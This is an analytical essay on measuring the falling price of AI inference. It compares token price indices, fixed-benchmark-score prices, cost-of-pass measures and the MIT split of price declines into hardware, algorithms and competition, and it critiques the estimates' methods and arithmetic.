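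Du's tiers are a problem because they sort models by price, which is also what Du measures. A flagship model that becomes cheap enough moves to another tier, and its fall in price drops out of the flagship trend. Du also applies the tier limits inconsistently. The middle-tier curve starts at about $61, twelve times the tier's upper limit, and Du's example of a typical middle-tier decline begins with GPT-4 at $30. The curves explain little of the variation in prices, so the half-lives only roughly describe a few dozen launches.

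### The price of a completed task

A token price index leaves out how many tokens a task takes. The August version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew this result in November. Artificial Analysis had measured tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to every earlier month. The three versions of the per-task index now show changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 log points a year, and all three confidence intervals include zero.

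Zhu's data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in an Epoch AI dataset, so they cannot be used to test the 13× annual fall in the price of a fixed score.

Zhu multiplies the price by the number of output tokens a model uses and does not include failed attempts. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), by PitchBook, which sells data to investors, multiplies the cost of input and output tokens by the expected number of attempts. Suppose one model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $0.15 and succeeds 90% of the time. The first costs $0.20 per success on average and the second about $0.17. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. If sellers charged this way, economists could observe the price of a task directly.

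### Token prices in national accounts

Economists need price indices to tell whether higher spending on AI means more AI or only higher prices. They divide growth in spending by growth in prices, so real output grows faster than spending when the price index falls. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in its consumer price index using matched models, without adjusting for quality. Zhu's results suggest that this method would miss most of the fall in the price of AI.

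In a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose a quality-adjusted alternative. They use the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and assume equal numbers of input and output tokens. The price per token fell 24.5% a year. When they divided each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's ECI, it fell 38.5%, or 1.6×, a year. They take this rate as evidence of how fast AI is getting cheaper relative to labour, which affects how far companies will replace labour with AI.

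Dividing price by an ECI score is hard to justify because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so at equal prices GPT-5 would appear 13% cheaper per unit of capability. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, GPT-5 would appear 40% cheaper. Zhu's regression avoids this problem because moving the zero point does not change its month effects. The draft's figures are also not quite consistent. The ECI growth it describes would add about 0.09 log points a year to the decline, but the reported gap between its two indices is 0.21.

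In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate a much faster decline. They group the models on OpenRouter into capability bands and track the lowest input price in each band, which fell about 97% a year. Because answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, they reduce this to 94%, or roughly 16× a year. Using the lowest price assumes that buyers switch whenever a cheaper equivalent appears, and it makes the index closer to a fixed-score price than to an average market price. The index also ignores output prices.

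Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew 2.4× in 2025, and that the real output of inference grew about 39× once they allowed for falling prices. The same spending would imply output growth of about 4× with Zhu's quality-adjusted rate of 1.67×, and about 2.6× with the matched-model rate. They warn that benchmark gains may not translate into economic value. They calculate that if all of the quality improvement had passed into final goods and services, it would have added as much as four percentage points to US economic growth in 2025.

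## Measuring the price of a fixed benchmark score

A fixed-score price is the least a buyer could pay at a given date for a model that reaches a chosen benchmark score. A quality-adjusted index instead averages over all the models on sale, including many that few customers would choose. Fixed-score prices show the fastest published declines, up to 900× a year, and much of the variation between these estimates comes from the analyst's choices.

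### The procedure

The analyst chooses a benchmark and a score, then lists every model that reaches the score, with its release date and price. Only models cheaper than all the earlier ones stay on the list. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their prices gives the rate of decline.

The table applies this to GPQA Diamond with a minimum score of 33%, which GPT-4 achieved in March 2023. The scores and prices come from Epoch AI. GPQA questions have four options, so 33% is only eight percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing.

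| Release date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls about 3.7 natural-log units a year, a 40× annual price decline. Other reasonable methods give very different rates. Using only the first and last prices gives 27× a year, and fitting a line to 22 monthly records of the lowest available price gives about 90×.

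The results differ because the price fell in steps. It dropped 46-fold in under eleven weeks in early 2024 and then hardly moved for seven months. Monthly figures heavily weight the long flat periods on either side of the drop, which steepens the line between them. The list of record-setting models has only six points, half of them within those eleven weeks. None of the three rates describes what a buyer would have seen in a typical year.

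### Andreessen Horowitz's estimate

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, made an early estimate for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He used MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and found old prices in the Internet Archive. Where input and output tokens had different prices, he took the simple average.

In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model on sale that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model with that score was Llama 3.2 3B, which the hosting company Together.ai sold for $0.06 per million tokens. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or 10× a year. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price fell about 62-fold in 20 months, or roughly 12× a year.

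Appenzeller considered only models from OpenAI, models from Anthropic and Meta's Llama family. Leaving out other developers can only make the lowest price look too high. If cheap rivals became more common over time, the estimate understates the decline. He also acknowledged that developers may have trained models on MMLU questions, and that some scores came from tests that gave the model worked examples first. His firm benefits from optimism about AI, but later estimates from other datasets mostly show a similar or faster decline.

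### Epoch AI's 2025 estimates

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski 2025, Epoch AI) applied the method to several scores on each of six benchmarks and found that prices fell by 9× to 900× a year. Its blended prices assume three input tokens per output token, the only mix that gives GPT-4 a price of $37.50 from list prices of $30 for input and $60 for output.

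Most of this range can appear within a single benchmark. The annual factors below follow from Epoch AI's fitted prices for GPQA Diamond.

| Minimum score | First model to reach it | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | Mar 2023–Dec 2024 | 40× |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023–Dec 2024 | 47× |
| 53% | GPT-4o | May–Dec 2024 | 870× |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024–Feb 2025 | 250× |

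Raising the minimum score from 50% to 53%, or about six of the exam's 198 questions, increases the estimated price decline from 47× to 870× per year, although both lines track almost the same prices. From May 2024, the cheapest model to meet either minimum was GPT-4o at $7.50, and in December it was Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, at $0.12. The 50% line also includes the preceding six months, when the price only halved. The 53% line starts just before the steep fall, so its 870× rate extrapolates a 60-fold fall over seven months to a full year.

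The price of scoring 68% on MMLU fell by a factor of 9 per year over 19 months, the low end of the range. Adamczewski noted that the fastest declines had all come in the most recent year and might not last.

### Epoch AI's 2026 report

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, made two main improvements. He used cost per question instead of price per token, so the estimates include the extra tokens that reasoning models use. He also combined many scores on five benchmarks into one average rate. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

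The cost of a given score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. In Roodman and Bye's summary, it fell 39–43% a quarter on games (7× to 10× a year) and 50–52% on mathematics (16× to 19×). The summary also describes 13× as the rate over the past five years, but the detailed data begin in 2023. For the earlier period, back to GPT-3's full release in November 2021, Roodman and Bye rely on what they call coarser evidence.

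Costs have fallen unevenly, which the averages don't show. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Data ending in spring 2026 would therefore have shown almost no decline.

Roodman and Bye also say that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than that of compute, four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. These are ratios of logarithmic rates. A fall of 13× a year is ln 13, or 2.56 log points. Dividing by six gives 0.43 log points a year, and e⁰·⁴³ is about 1.5, so the comparison implies that compute became about 1.5× cheaper each year. Dividing 13 by 6 would wrongly give 2.2× a year.

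The battery figures confirm this reading. TechSpot reports that lithium battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is 4.6 log points over 33 years, or 0.14 a year. A decline of 2.56 log points a year is about 18 times as fast.

The 1.5× for compute is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49× for AI chips, but Roodman's compute series covers 1940 to 2001, before companies designed chips for AI. The comparison also sets a few years of AI prices against averages over several decades, which can hide short periods of much faster decline. It is therefore better evidence that AI prices are falling unusually fast than that they are falling at a record rate.

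### The o3 example

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. They write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025 and that it could reach this score for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall in price.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) and TechSpot both repeat a January 2025 date for o3, but OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April 2025. The January date matches o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model released on 31 January.

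The cost suggests that o3 is the right model but the date is wrong. At o3's launch price of $40 per million output tokens, 30 cents buys about 7,500 tokens, a plausible amount of thinking for a hard science question. At o3-mini's price of $4.40, it would buy about 68,000. The date error matters because the annual rate of decline depends on how long the fall took. Counting from January gives about 85× a year, and counting from April gives about 170×.

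The end price is uncertain too, because OpenAI has cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since launch. If $0.0004 is the reduced price, the price had fallen only about 145-fold by Luna's release. If it is the launch price, the price had fallen more than 3,600-fold by September 2026. With any of these dates and prices, the decline is much steeper than the 13× average, so this example is not a typical case.

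### Why the decline slows with age

Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Costs fall 66% a quarter at first, equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, they fall 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye call this half as fast, which is true of the percentages, but in log points the rate drops from 4.3 a year to 1.5, which is closer to a third. The 75× is a starting rate, and no score's price falls that fast for a whole year. If the rate in log points falls steadily between the two figures, a score becomes about 38× cheaper in its first year and about 9× cheaper in its second. That is about 350× over two years, compared with 169× at a constant 13× a year and more than 5,600× at a constant 75×.

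Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology lower the price. Companies also often release an expensive flagship first and a smaller model of similar ability soon afterwards. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored 79% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI released GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o mini nine weeks later at $0.26, a 29-fold drop in the price of that score.

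A different effect slows the decline for old scores. Once the cheapest model on sale can reach a score, the price of that score can fall only when a company offers something cheaper, and sellers offer few models below a certain price. In the same 2025 data, the cheapest model for scores of 44%, 65% and 68% on MMLU was eventually the same one, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, at $0.07 per million tokens. It scored 75%, so buyers who needed only 44% were paying for ability they did not use.

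This makes the average rate depend on which scores an analyst includes. A dataset with many recently reached scores will show a faster decline than one with old scores, even in the same market. It also helps explain the very high rates in Adamczewski's estimates, where the 870× line covers only the first seven months after a model reached the score.

### Price per token or price per question

Price per token is easier to collect because it doesn't require running the benchmark and counting tokens, but it leaves out differences in how many tokens models use per question.

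Epoch AI checked for this problem in 2025 and reported, in a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words, that the costs of running benchmarks had fallen about as fast as prices per token, based on six cost trends. But none of the record-setting models in the 2025 dataset was a reasoning model, so the check does not show that the two rates stayed close afterwards. Token counts also have to come from the right period, which is why Zhu withdrew the per-task index.

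Even a cost per question leaves out part of what a buyer spends. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, a reader named Mira argued that open-ended work also requires retries, checks and human approval, and that the full cost of a finished job probably falls much more slowly than 13× a year. No published series measures that full cost, but the argument is plausible because salaries do not fall with token prices. As AI gets cheaper, human approval makes up a larger share of the total.

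### Allowing for wrong answers

A fixed-score price ignores how far a model exceeds the minimum. A model that scores 76% and one that scores 95% both count as reaching 75%. Erol and colleagues (2025) avoid the cutoff with a measure they call cost-of-pass:

> cost-of-pass = average cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct

This allows for failed attempts, as PitchBook's calculation does. Erol and colleagues then take the lowest value among all available models and a human expert, whose fee sets an upper limit, so even a task that no model can do has a price.

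The formula assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer. A model that costs $0.001 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.02, so it appears to cost about a third as much as one that costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time ($0.0625). But the buyer would get 19 wrong answers for every right one, and would have to check them all. The assumption is reasonable for code that a program can test automatically, but much less so for a medical question.

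According to *The Price of Progress*, Erol and colleagues found that the cost-of-pass fell 24.5× a year on MATH-500 and 3.23× a year on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition. Those are halving times of 2.6 and 7.1 months. The rates lie on either side of Roodman's 16× to 19× for mathematics and differ by a factor of 7.6, although both tests cover the same subject. The expert's fee, which sets an upper limit on the cost-of-pass, may account for some of the gap. If models were poor at a task when the data began, the fee limited the starting price and left less room for it to fall.

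### WeirdML and Aider Polyglot

Two coding benchmarks can be used to check the estimates because they record what each model's attempts cost. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, in which a model writes code and improves it over five rounds. Aider Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages. For both, the calculation tracks the cheapest model at each five-point step in accuracy and compares its cost with that of the first model to reach that step. The main estimate is that costs halve about every two months.

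Roodman's estimate of 13× a year is a halving every 3.2 months. A halving every two months compounds to 64× a year, an annual factor about five times as large. The WeirdML and Aider results also depend on how the line is fitted.

| Errors that the fit minimises | WeirdML halving time | WeirdML annual factor | Aider halving time | Aider annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In cost | 2.37 months | 33× | 2.43 months | 31× |
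| In both cost and time | 1.99 months | 65× | 1.41 months | 365× |
| In time | 1.67 months | 150× | 1.03 months | 3,200× |

All three fits would give the same halving time if the points lay exactly on a line. The more the points scatter, the more the three estimates differ. The ratio of the shortest halving time to the longest equals the share of the variation that a straight line explains, which is about 70% for WeirdML and 42% for Aider. The Aider data cover little more than a year and leave out many small, cheap models.

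The first row is the best choice for a forecast because a forecaster wants to predict the cost at a given date, and release dates are known exactly, so the scatter is in the costs. It gives a decline of a little over 30× a year on both benchmarks, which is slower than the headline rate but faster than Roodman's 13×.

Part of the remaining difference could arise because the curves mostly cover the early period, when prices fall fastest. Each curve starts when a model first reaches a given accuracy, and the data span only two years for WeirdML and about one for Aider. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post on the software company's blog, gives a similar rate from newer data. Using Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task, it finds that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

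Most of the WeirdML costs come from runs in the summer of 2025, but the calculation assigns them to each model's release date. This works for closed models, whose sellers rarely change old prices. It can overstate the rate of decline for open-weight models, because several companies host each one and may have cut their prices since its release. For example, GPT-4 from June 2023 cost about $0.60 a task, about 430 times as much as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, at $0.0014. The price fell by nearly 60× a year if the Llama figure is dated to the model's release in December 2024, but by about 21× a year if it is dated to the summer of 2025, when someone paid that price.

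Release order also matters. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini on the same day. If o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the cost of 35% accuracy on WeirdML would have appeared to fall sharply in one day. Sampling the data once a month reduces this effect but does not remove it.

### Leaked questions and lucky scores

Leaked benchmark questions, which Shah raised as a problem for catch-up rates, also make the measured price of a fixed score fall too fast. The method is especially vulnerable because it uses the cheapest model that reaches the score, which is often the one whose score most overstates its ability. A single misleading score has less effect on averages such as Zhu's, although suspect benchmarks affected Zhu's estimate too.

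The annual rate of price decline for a 53% score on GPQA depends heavily on one model, Phi 4. If an analyst distrusted Phi 4's score and removed it, the next models to lower the price would be DeepSeek-V3, at $0.48 two weeks later, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18 in February 2025. The annual rate would drop from 870× to about 150×, even though the price would reach nearly the same level less than two months later than it did with Phi 4. A suspect score can therefore distort a rate measured over a few months while having little effect on one measured over several years.

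Chance has a similar effect. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and a model whose true accuracy is 73% has about a one in four chance of scoring at least 75% on a single run. If dozens of cheap models are just below the cutoff, a few will probably pass by luck, and the cheapest of them determines the measured price. Running the test several times or requiring a model to beat the cutoff by a margin would reduce this bias.

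Old benchmarks also stop being informative as scores approach the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and AIME 2025 as legacy tests. These are convenient for measuring price trends because many models of different ages have been tested on them. But the leading models passed 75% on GPQA long ago, and the price of reaching that score may be a poor guide to the price of the long agent tasks companies now buy AI for.

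### Subsidised prices

All of these estimates use the price the customer pays, which may be less than the seller's cost. Nils Lehr, another commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run large losses. He suggested adding those losses to the price, which he expected would make the curve much flatter.

A constant subsidy, such as always charging half of costs, would not change how fast prices fall. The subsidy has to grow for prices to fall faster than costs, and even a large change has a limited effect on the annual rate over several years. If sellers charged twice their costs in 2023 and half their costs in 2026, that change alone would make prices fall fourfold over three years, or about 1.6× a year. Removing it from a 13× annual decline would leave about 8× a year.

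The effect could be much larger over a few months. If a company launches a model below cost to attract customers, the fixed-score price drops immediately. Because the method keeps only record lows, that drop stays in the data even if the company later raises the price.

Open-weight models offer a partial check, since several hosts can compete to sell the same model and none can charge a premium for exclusive access. *how fast is algorithmic progress in ai inference*, a post on LessWrong, finds that prices for open-licence models have fallen significantly more slowly than prices for all models together, and at more similar rates across quality levels. This suggests that some of the fastest declines happen because an early seller loses its premium, which can happen only once for each score.

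## Splitting a price decline into hardware, algorithms and margins

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score can fall because chips get cheaper, because a model needs less computation to give the same answer, or because sellers accept thinner margins. Forecasters need to separate these causes because sellers can cut margins only so far, while chips and methods could keep improving for years. Sellers don't publish the breakdown, so researchers have to infer it from prices. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this in *The Price of Progress*, posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026.

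### The MIT study's design

The MIT researchers estimated what it would have cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's test records, by the prices that Artificial Analysis listed between April 2024 and November 2025, which they recovered from the Internet Archive. Where several companies hosted a model, they used the lowest price. A model whose price changed appears more than once, so the GPQA Diamond data contain 138 prices for 93 models. The other two benchmarks are OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

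They then fitted a formula to each benchmark:

> ln(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + a × log-odds of the score + b × date

The coefficient a measures how much more a better score costs, and b measures how the cost of a given score changes over time. On GPQA, b was about −1.67 a year, so the cost of a given score fell by a factor of e¹·⁶⁷, or about 5.3, each year.

That figure comes only from models on the price-performance frontier. The researchers removed any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, reasoning that a buyer who cares about cost would not choose it. This left 53 of the 135 GPQA prices in the regression. They also left out price rises that occurred because a cheap host had stopped offering a model. Leaving these out is reasonable for tracking technology, but it removes some price rises while keeping the price cuts.

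To separate technology from margins, the researchers fitted the same formula to open-weight models alone. Any company can host these models, so a host that charged far above its costs would lose customers to a cheaper one. The researchers therefore treat the decline in open-weight prices as a decline in the cost of serving models. This doesn't require prices to equal costs, because a constant markup or subsidy does not change the rate of decline.

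### The arithmetic for GPQA and AIME

The split uses two trends from the study and one from outside it:

> competition factor = decline for all models ÷ decline for open-weight models
>
> algorithmic factor = decline for open-weight models ÷ improvement in hardware

On GPQA, the cost of a given score fell 5.32× a year for all frontier models and 4.60× for open-weight ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.15× for competition. For hardware, the researchers used Rahman's estimate for AI chips, which they read as a 30% annual fall in cost, or 1.43×. Dividing 4.60 by 1.43 leaves 3.22× for algorithms. The table shows the same calculation for AIME, with each cause's share of the decline in log points.

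| Cause | GPQA factor | Share of GPQA decline | AIME factor | Share of AIME decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15× | 9% | 2.49× | 37% |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
| Algorithms | 3.22× | 70% | 3.28× | 48% |
| Total | 5.32× | 100% | 11.66× | 100% |

The total decline was more than twice as large on AIME, but the algorithmic factors are almost the same. Open-weight prices fell at nearly the same rate on both benchmarks (4.60× and 4.68×), so the calculation attributes the whole difference to competition. The agreement between the algorithmic factors is weaker support than it looks, because both calculations use the same hardware figure and price lists.

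The competition factor is very uncertain. The 90% confidence intervals for the two AIME trends are 5.3× to 25.9× for all models and 1.9× to 11.3× for open-weight models. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for their ratio would run from about 0.8× to 8×, which includes 1×, meaning no effect. The real interval could be narrower because the samples probably share some models, but the researchers do not report it. They describe the factor as the closed-weight trend divided by the open-weight trend, but their tables give a trend for all models instead of one for closed-weight models. Including open-weight models in that trend probably makes the competition factor smaller.

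For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers had only 13 frontier prices, and the interval for the annual decline ran from 0.7× (a price rise) to 32×. Almost all the models were closed, so the researchers could not estimate an open-weight trend.

### Faster declines at higher scores

A single rate for each benchmark also hides large differences between score levels. When the researchers grouped models by GPQA score and tracked the cheapest in each group, prices fell 31× a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7× in the lowest. If hardware contributed 1.43× to both, algorithms and competition together contributed about 22× in the highest group and 1.2× in the lowest.

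Competition explains some of this. In the group scoring 40% to 60%, the lowest price across all models dropped suddenly but the lowest open-weight price did not, so the researchers suspect that closed-model sellers cut their margins. But open-weight prices also fell faster at higher scores, so competition probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that developers of stronger models made more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Roodman and Bye found that price declines slow as a score gets older, and this probably contributes too, since models reached the highest scores most recently.

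The 3.2× is therefore an average over this mix of models. A buyer who needs only a low score can expect much smaller savings.

### How firm the algorithmic factor is

The hardware step misreads Rahman's figure, which is 1.30×, not 1.43×. Other hardware estimates are also defensible, and each gives a different algorithmic factor.

| Hardware rate | Basis | GPQA algorithmic factor | AIME algorithmic factor |
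|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30× | Rahman's figure, read correctly | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| 1.43× | Rahman's figure as the MIT researchers used it | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 1.45× | Epoch AI's average for 2023–2025, without inflation adjustment | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| 2.0× | Epoch AI's approximate rate since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 2.3× |

The 1.45× rate suits the study better than Epoch AI's headline 1.49× because it is in nominal dollars, as token prices are. It is close to the mistaken 1.43×, so the effects of correcting the error and updating the source nearly cancel out.

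The 2.0× rate covers almost the same months as the study but describes newly bought chips. Hosts also run older ones, so their average costs probably fell more slowly. Dividing by a chip rate also assumes chips are a host's only cost. If chips made up 60% of the bill and other costs per answer stayed the same, a 1.43× improvement in chips would lower the total by 18%. The hardware factor would then be 1.22×, and the algorithmic factor would rise to 3.8×.

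Statistical uncertainty matters more than the hardware rate. With hardware at 1.43×, the 90% interval for the annual GPQA algorithmic factor is 1.5× to 6.8×, which compounds to about 3.6× to 310× over three years. Even this range assumes the hardware rate is known exactly.

The result also depends on counting only frontier models. When the MIT researchers included every open-weight model, the GPQA price decline was 1.21× a year. After the hardware adjustment, the algorithmic factor was 0.85×, which would mean that models became less efficient, though the interval of 0.4× to 1.7× is also consistent with no progress. On AIME, including every open-weight model lowered the algorithmic factor from 3.3× to 1.9×.

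Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argue that models off the frontier are not a good guide to cost, because companies build models for many purposes, such as speed or skill at other tasks. They were less sure in an earlier version of the work on LessWrong, where they wrote that they did "not quite know why" the trend for all models was so much smaller.

The frontier filter may be part of the explanation, because it can show a decline even when prices have no trend. Suppose companies release ten equally good models, one a month, at random prices. The first model always passes the filter, and each later one passes only if it is cheaper than all those before it. On average about three models pass, and their prices always fall over time. Buyers still benefit when the lowest price falls, but some of that fall may come from a growing number of sellers rather than better methods. The true algorithmic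 factor is probably below the frontier estimate and above the estimate for all models.

The researchers also ran the regression the other way round, predicting the log-odds of a score from the date and the cost, which gives a higher estimate. On the GPQA frontier, a year added 0.68 to the log-odds and a tenfold increase in cost added 0.57. They do not state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 fits their other results. A year of progress therefore had the same effect as raising the cost by 0.68 ÷ 0.57 = 1.19 powers of ten, which implies a cost decline of about 16× a year instead of 5.3×. The same calculation gives about 29× for AIME instead of 11.7×.

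The results differ in much the same way as the WeirdML fits did, because the first regression attributes all the scatter to costs and the second attributes it all to scores. The true rate probably lies between the two. The researchers did not publish the second regression for open-weight models alone, so the split into causes cannot be repeated with it.

### A check with prices from a single date

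The LessWrong version skips the hardware step. Gundlach and colleagues collected prices for models of different ages at about the same time, in mid-2025. Hosts were running old and new models on the same generation of chips, so cheaper hardware could not explain why a newer model cost less than an older one with the same score.

In a regression that adjusts for MMLU-Pro scores, prices of open-weight models fell about 3× to 4× a year. Tracking the cheapest model in each of three score groups instead gave declines of 7× to 28×, with a geometric mean of 11.8×. The first result is close to the later study's 3.2×, even though the regression needs no estimate of hardware progress.

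This design uses prices per token, so it misses differences in how many tokens models need. Few hosts may still offer an old model, and with less competition its price can stay high for reasons unrelated to its efficiency, which would make progress look faster. Input prices also fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so someone paying for long reasoning outputs would save less than an average price suggests.

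### What counts as an algorithm here

The algorithmic factor is whatever remains of the open-weight price decline after the hardware adjustment. Better model designs are only one part of it.

Smaller models probably account for a large part of the decline. A model that reaches the same score with fewer active parameters needs less arithmetic and memory traffic to run. In *The Price of Progress*, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the frontier at medium and high costs, while ordinary models remained cheapest at low scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so their advantage may also come from better data or training.

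Hosts can also get more from chips they already have. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that a data-centre chip serving 64 requests at once delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as one serving a single request. If more customers arrive, a host's cost per answer falls without any new invention until its chips are full. The paper also found that each step down in the numerical precision of a model's stored parameters cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5.

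Serving software belongs here too. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, and reduced its total serving costs by 20%. Improvements to speculative decoding also raised the efficiency of producing tokens by more than 15%. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the large model produces several tokens in one pass when the guesses are right.

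Some of the remainder may come from hardware, because the adjustment uses peak speeds. If the 1.8× gap between useful capacity and raw arithmetic in Li's figures had also existed during the MIT study, the 3.2× attributed to algorithms would shrink to about 1.8×. The gap could have been smaller then, because answering exam questions is a different workload from running agents.

The calculation also counts changes in hosts' margins as algorithmic progress, including any cuts hosts made during those months to win customers. A reader of the LessWrong post questioned whether the lowest open-weight price matches the cost of serving a model. Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts set prices for quick responses, which cost more to provide, and hoped that taking the cheapest host for each model would reduce the problem. They knew of no data that would test how close prices are to costs.

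### The comparison with *Intelligence per Watt*

The MIT researchers support their figure of 3× a year by comparing it with the 3.1× gain that Saad-Falcon and colleagues found after controlling for hardware, but the two figures measure different things over different periods.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. They tested these models on more than a million chat and reasoning questions and measured the power each chip drew. A model had to answer reasoning questions correctly, while its chat replies were judged by another model on whether they were at least as good as those of a much larger model. The study's main measure is accuracy divided by power in watts. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

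| Year | Model and chip | Questions answered successfully | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3× in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute 3.1× to models, based on the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%, and 1.7× to hardware, based on the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts.

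A gain of 3.1× over two years is about 1.8× a year, well below the MIT estimate. (One caption in the paper gives the period as 16 months, which would make it about 2.3× a year.) The larger problem is that the MIT figure measures a fall in cost at a fixed score, while the 3.1× measures a rise in the score. A threefold rise in accuracy could correspond to almost any fall in cost. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so from 71.3% it could rise by at most another 1.4×, however cheap models became.

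A fairer comparison would measure how much less computing a 2025 model needs to match the 2023 one. Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, answered 49.6% of the questions correctly on average. Mixtral, which uses about 12.9 billion parameters for each token, answered 23.2% correctly. The newer model did more than twice as well with less than a third of the parameters per token, which implies that the computing needed per token fell by at least 1.8× a year. The reduction per answer could be smaller if the newer model writes longer answers.

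The split between models and hardware also depends on the unit. Models contributed more than hardware to the gain in accuracy per watt, but a watt measures how fast a chip uses energy, so this measure ignores how long an answer takes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found an 18× gain in accuracy per joule, which counts the total energy for each answer. Models still contributed 3.1×, but hardware's contribution rose to 5.9× because newer chips also finished sooner. Energy per answer is closer to what the MIT researchers were studying, since a chip that finishes sooner can serve more customers.

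The comparison is therefore weak support for the MIT estimate. The single-date prices are a better check, although they come from the same team.

### OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna

Zhu found that most sellers leave the price of an existing model unchanged. An exception in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a price change, even for a single model. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three new OpenAI models, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when it launched on 9 July. On 30 July, OpenAI cut both prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20.

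OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the lower prices as passing on to customers the savings from "years of improvements" in how the company builds and serves its models. But years of improvements cannot explain why the same model, Luna, cost five times as much three weeks earlier, unless the savings reached it only after its launch.

The savings that OpenAI has quantified are too small to explain the 80% price cut, which is a 5× reduction. A 20% reduction in serving costs is 1.25×, and 15% more efficient token generation is 1.15×. Together they make about 1.44×, which leaves another 3.5× to explain. OpenAI also wrote that better load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly across its chips, had "dramatically reduced" costs, but it gave no figure.

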